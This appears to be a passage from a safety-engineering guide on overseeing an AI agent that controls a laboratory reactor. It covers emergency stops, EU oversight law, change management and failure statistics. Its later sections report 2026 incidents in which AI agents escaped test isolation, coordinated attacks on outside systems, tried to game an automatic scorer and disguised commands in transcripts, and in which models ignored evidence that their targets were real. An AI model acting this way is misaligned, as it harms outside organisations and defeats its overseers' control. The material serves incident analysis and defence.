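| What someone stops | Pump | Stirrer | Main cooling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Stays at its last rate | On | On | Reagent keeps flowing until the 200 mL limit stops it |
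| The pump | Off | On | On | The remaining reagent reacts while the cooling removes its heat |
| Power to all the equipment | Off | Off | Off | The reaction continues without stirring or the main cooling |

A button that cuts all the power is a poor way to stop this reactor, though it suits a robot arm that stays put when its motors stop. The reaction doesn't need electricity, but the equipment that controls its heat does. The spring-opened valve now supplies backup coolant during a power cut, but the coolant cools only the reactor's wall. Without stirring, the middle of a thick mixture could stay hot while a thermocouple near the wall shows a safe temperature. The reviewers tested the valve with water, which mixes more easily, so their result may not apply to the real mixture.

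The emergency button should therefore cut power only to the pump, and the stirrer should have a battery. The laboratory can then define its *safe state*, a condition in which it can leave the process without causing harm. In this state, the pump is locked off, the sampling port is closed, and the stirrer and cooling are running. During a power cut, the battery and the backup coolant take over, and both must last until the remaining reagent has reacted or someone can make the reactor safe another way.

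Stopping the pump should be easier than restarting it. Anyone in the room should be able to press the stop button, and the operator should be able to stop the pump remotely. The temperature trip should stop it automatically. So should losing the agent's signal for one minute, since a hosted model can go offline during a run. The agent can always set the pump to 0. Only an authorised person should be able to release the stop, and only after finding out what caused it. Neither the agent nor the return of power should restart the pump.

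People also have to be willing to stop a run. In one of Mylius's scenarios, staff delayed a shutdown because the project was urgent. The laboratory should therefore state in writing that a technician may stop a run without permission, and that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

The laboratory can test the stop with water in place of reagent:

| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Press the button while the agent is sending pump commands | The pump stops within 30 seconds and ignores further commands, while the stirrer and cooling keep running |
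| Disconnect the agent during dosing | The pump stops within 90 seconds: one minute to detect the loss and 30 seconds to stop |
| Cut the power, then restore it | The stirrer and coolant keep working, and the pump stays off until a person releases it |
| Heat the trip's thermocouple past its limit | The pump stops without anyone acting |
| Tell a technician, without warning, that the reactor is overheating | The technician finds and presses the button in time |

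The laboratory should repeat these tests regularly, because a battery can go flat or a valve can stick without affecting normal runs. The water tests can't show how well the backup coolant cools an unstirred reaction mixture, so the chemists need separate heat measurements.

### The human oversight duty in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and ignore or override its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

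The two articles cover much of what approval needs, but they don't specify how often an overseer must catch a dangerous request. An organisation could appoint a trained operator and install a stop button without ever finding out whether the operator reads the requests.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the dosing agent may fall outside the Act. A company that used the same agent to manufacture chemicals couldn't rely on that exemption and would have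 to check whether its system counts as high-risk.

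## Changes and incidents that invalidate an analysis

A hazard analysis is valid only while its assumptions are true, so the reviewers in the invented laboratory released the dosing agent for only one reactor, one reagent and one model version. Eight kinds of change should reopen the analysis.

| Change | Example in the dosing laboratory | What it could invalidate |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | Every test of the agent's behaviour |
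| Prompt | Someone adds "finish all runs by 5 pm" | Tests in which the agent was never in a hurry |
| Tools | The temperature tool goes back to reading the archive | The assumption that readings are at most 1 minute old |
| Permissions | The agent regains write access to the notebook | The list of what the agent can do |
| Equipment | A technician fits a larger pump | The 5 mL/min cap, if the software sets it as a share of the pump's maximum |
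| Materials | The laboratory buys a stronger reagent | Every calculation of heat |
| Staffing | Runs continue overnight with nobody in the room | The assumption that someone can press the stop button |
| Operating limits | The manager raises the upper limit from 70 to 75 °C | The time available after a cooling failure, which falls from 5 minutes to 2.5 |

The analysts don't have to repeat the whole analysis after each change. For example, a stronger reagent doesn't affect who can write to the notebook. If the analysts recorded the assumptions behind each conclusion, they can quickly find the parts a change affects. They should also look at recent changes together. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

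### Management of change

In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe failed two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. The process industries now use a procedure called management of change to review such modifications before start-up.

The US process safety rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1992, requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers before the changed process starts. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification,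 such as a new valve of the same size, material and pressure rating. Employers must revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, even if they think nothing has changed.

This procedure works well for changes that the laboratory makes itself, including edits to the prompt, as long as staff treat those edits as seriously as changes to the piping. It works badly when the supplier updates the model, because the procedure starts when somebody proposes a change, and nobody at the laboratory proposed the update. The new model also can't count as a replacement in kind, as a valve with the same specification would, because no specification describes how a language model will behave with a late schedule and an old notebook.

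The laboratory can adapt the procedure by having software compare the model's version with the approved one before each run and refuse to start if they differ. This check will not detect a change if the supplier alters the model without changing its name. The laboratory also needs a contract that keeps the approved version available and requires notice before the supplier withdraws it.

### Change plans agreed in advance

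The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, sets the results each must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. If the retrained program doesn't achieve the required results, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

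This approach depends on knowing what will change. The manufacturer in the example knows because it chooses the images and does the retraining. The dosing laboratory learns about a new model when the supplier announces it and may never learn what the supplier altered, so it can't describe the change in advance or assess its effects.

The laboratory could still borrow the testing part by agreeing with its reviewers on the tests that any new version must pass, the results that would rule it out, and how to return to the old version. The tests should use fixed limits rather than compare each version with the last. Otherwise, ten updates could all pass, each slightly worse than the one before. A version that passed could be used in supervised trials with water, but a person would still decide whether the agent may handle reagent again.

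### What 299 clean runs show after an update

Suppose the agent completed 299 test runs with version A of the model and never sent an excessive dose command. By the 3/n bound, the laboratory can claim that the agent fails in fewer than 1 run in 100. If the supplier then replaces A with version B, the claim still applies to A, but the laboratory can't use those runs to estimate the failure rate with B.

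The laboratory might argue that the two versions are nearly the same. Let *d* be the share of runs in which B would fail and A would not. Then:

B's failure rate ≤ A's failure rate + d

If *d* is below 1 in 100, B fails in fewer than 2 runs in 100. But to show that *d* is that small, the laboratory needs about 299 comparisons in which B never fails. That is as much work as testing B from the beginning, and it supports a weaker claim.

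The old runs are still evidence that the pump and sensors work under the kinds of command A sent. Software can also replay the recorded readings and schedules to B, without a reactor, and check the commands B sends. One dangerous command is enough to reject B. A replay with no dangerous commands is less informative, because once B chooses a different pump rate from A's, the recorded temperatures no longer match how the reactor would have responded.

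Frequent updates may prevent the laboratory from ever collecting enough evidence. At 200 runs a year and an update every four months, each version completes about 67 runs. Even if none of those runs fails, they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 4.4%.

Updates can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside its sandbox in 25.8% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series in between 0.6% and 1.6%. The models ran without their usual product safeguards, so these aren't rates for everyday use. Behaviour improved with each of these updates, but a laboratory can't assume that the next one will also improve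 it.

### Controls that never relied on the model

Physical safeguards still work after a model update. A bottle that holds 20 mL still can't supply 200 mL, the spring still opens the coolant valve, and the switch still stops the pump when the sampling port is open. Analysts can no longer rely on instructions in the prompt or earlier trials of the agent's behaviour. The measured rate at which the operator refuses the agent's plans is also doubtful, because the new model may write more convincing ones.

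The limiter and the temperature trip are harder to classify. In the earlier calculation, each failed 1 time in 100, the agent sent an excessive dose command in 1 run in 100, and the reactor overheated 0.0002 times a year. Suppose version B sends one such command in every run:

200 × 1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.02 a year

Both devices work as well as before, but they now receive a hundred times as many dangerous commands. If B also repeats each rejected command until it has tried 50 times, the limiter lets at least one through in about 40% of runs, and the figure rises to about 0.8 a year. The old result therefore did rely on the model, because it assumed that the model would rarely send dangerous commands and wouldn't keep repeating them. A laboratory can avoid this by limiting retries and calculating the risk as if the agent always sends a dangerous command. If that risk is acceptable, a higher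 rate of dangerous commands can't invalidate the result.

A control also loses its value if the agent can switch it off. An agent can reach a limiter on a computer it can log in to, but not a trip wired directly to the pump's power supply. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems that their developers had believed were inaccessible to them.

### The 2026 incidents

Both companies were measuring how well their models could break into computer systems. They had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and two Anthropic accounts, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

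| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, January to July |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents |
| Assumption that failed | The agents couldn't reach the internet or communicate with each other | The test environment had no internet connection |
| Control absent or ineffective | Network isolation, and a response to earlier alerts | A check of the isolation before each test, and live monitoring |
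| Corrective action | Separate layers of network isolation, wider monitoring, and a duty to pause if staff can't rule out a real problem | Check the isolation before every test, confirm that the task is solvable, state its limits, and stop runs that break them |

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the evaluations, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day,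 and the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them. That is slightly harsh, since on 5 July OpenAI did repair the weaknesses it had found. But it still assumed that the agents were isolated, although they had just disproved this.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's figures support this. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

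OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers wouldn't stop an agent that was trying to fool the scorer. The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so their explanation isn't conclusive.

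In Anthropic's incidents, the models could reach the internet without escaping a sealed environment. The company and its evaluation partner both believed that the machines had no internet access, and the prompt told the models so. Anthropic found three incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and said it saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The criticism became stronger when Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

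Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that they were not in a simulation, and that Anthropic should not have relied so much on the models' own account. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

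A wrong network setting and the models' behaviour both contributed to these incidents. Anthropic therefore has to correct the setting and also change its training and its tests, which it says "did not anticipate" the incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a related case in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the test did not assume isolation, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The assumption that failed was presumably that the model would stay within its task.

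### Would a hazard analysis have caught these?

An analyst could reasonably have written this unsafe control action beforehand: "Staff start the evaluation while the agents can reach outside systems." The tests were meant to find out how well the models could break into computers, so a break-in outside the test was an obvious hazard. STPA doesn't require the analyst to predict the exact weakness an agent will use.

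Writing the hazard down wouldn't necessarily have prevented the incident. At Anthropic, an analyst would probably have asked whether the test machines had internet access, and both the company and its partner would have answered no. The analysis would have helped only if it had led someone to test the connection, which is a modest requirement. The reviewers of the dosing agent made a similar check when they compared the task description with the agent's exported permissions.

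The OpenAI case is harder to judge. Before May, a competent team might have listed an isolation failure, rated it Remote and accepted the risk. Predicting that hundreds of agents would organise an attack together would have been much harder. OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind, and blaming the analysts for missing it would be hindsight.

After 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents in these evaluations had defeated a control, so a rule that reopens the analysis whenever an assumption fails would have applied before the tests resumed. Reviewers might still have approved the repairs, but they would have had to ask what else the agents could reach. OpenAI says its leaders didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The incidents are therefore better evidence for reopening an analysis after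 a warning than for the idea that a first analysis can predict everything.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is another judgement made with hindsight, because the company expanded the system after studying this incident. A fairer test would use failures that the system's designers hadn't seen.

The rates don't transfer to a reactor, because these agents had instructions to break into something and ran with fewer safeguards. The role of impossible tasks is more relevant. If the manager schedules twelve 40-minute runs in an eight-hour shift, the agent has no time to empty the reactor between runs and can't meet its goal safely. The schedule should be achievable. The agent should also be able to report that it can't finish, and nobody should treat that report as a failure.

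### What incident and near-miss records must contain

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't. The US process safety rule requires employers to investigate a near miss if it could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release of chemicals, and to begin within 48 hours. For outside investigations of AI incidents, METR wants to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and whether the planned fixes address the root cause, according to The Decoder. For an agent's task, a useful record contains:

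- What happened, with times, and how bad it could have been.
- The exact configuration, including the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and equipment.
- The protections that worked, those that didn't, and those that nothing tested.
- The assumption in the hazard analysis that proved false.
- The evidence, and whether the agent could have altered it.
- The likely cause, with what is still uncertain.
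- Who decided to continue or stop, and why.
- The corrective action, who is responsible for it, and the test that will show whether it worked.
- The number of similar runs without the event, so that analysts can estimate a rate.

The point about evidence comes from the Hugging Face case. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different logs. Either way, a laboratory's records should include measurements the agent can't alter, such as those from the flow meter.

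Records also need a date and a way to correct them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary dates the events from April to July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. The summary matched what Anthropic had published by then. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed the January incident and gave more weight to the models' behaviour, so an analyst who relied on the original entry would have an incomplete account of the cause.

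Minor events are also worth recording. METR had two security incidents in the spring, both involving outside attackers rather than AI agents (METR, 2026). It believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Suppose the limiter in the dosing laboratory blocks an excessive dose command in 3 of the first 20 runs after an update. The laboratory should stop using the new version with reagent and reopen the analysis, even though the limiter worked and the reactor never went above 61 °C. The hazard analysis assumed that the agent sends such a command in 1 run in 100. If that were still true, the chance of three or more affected runs in 20 would be about 1 in 1,000.
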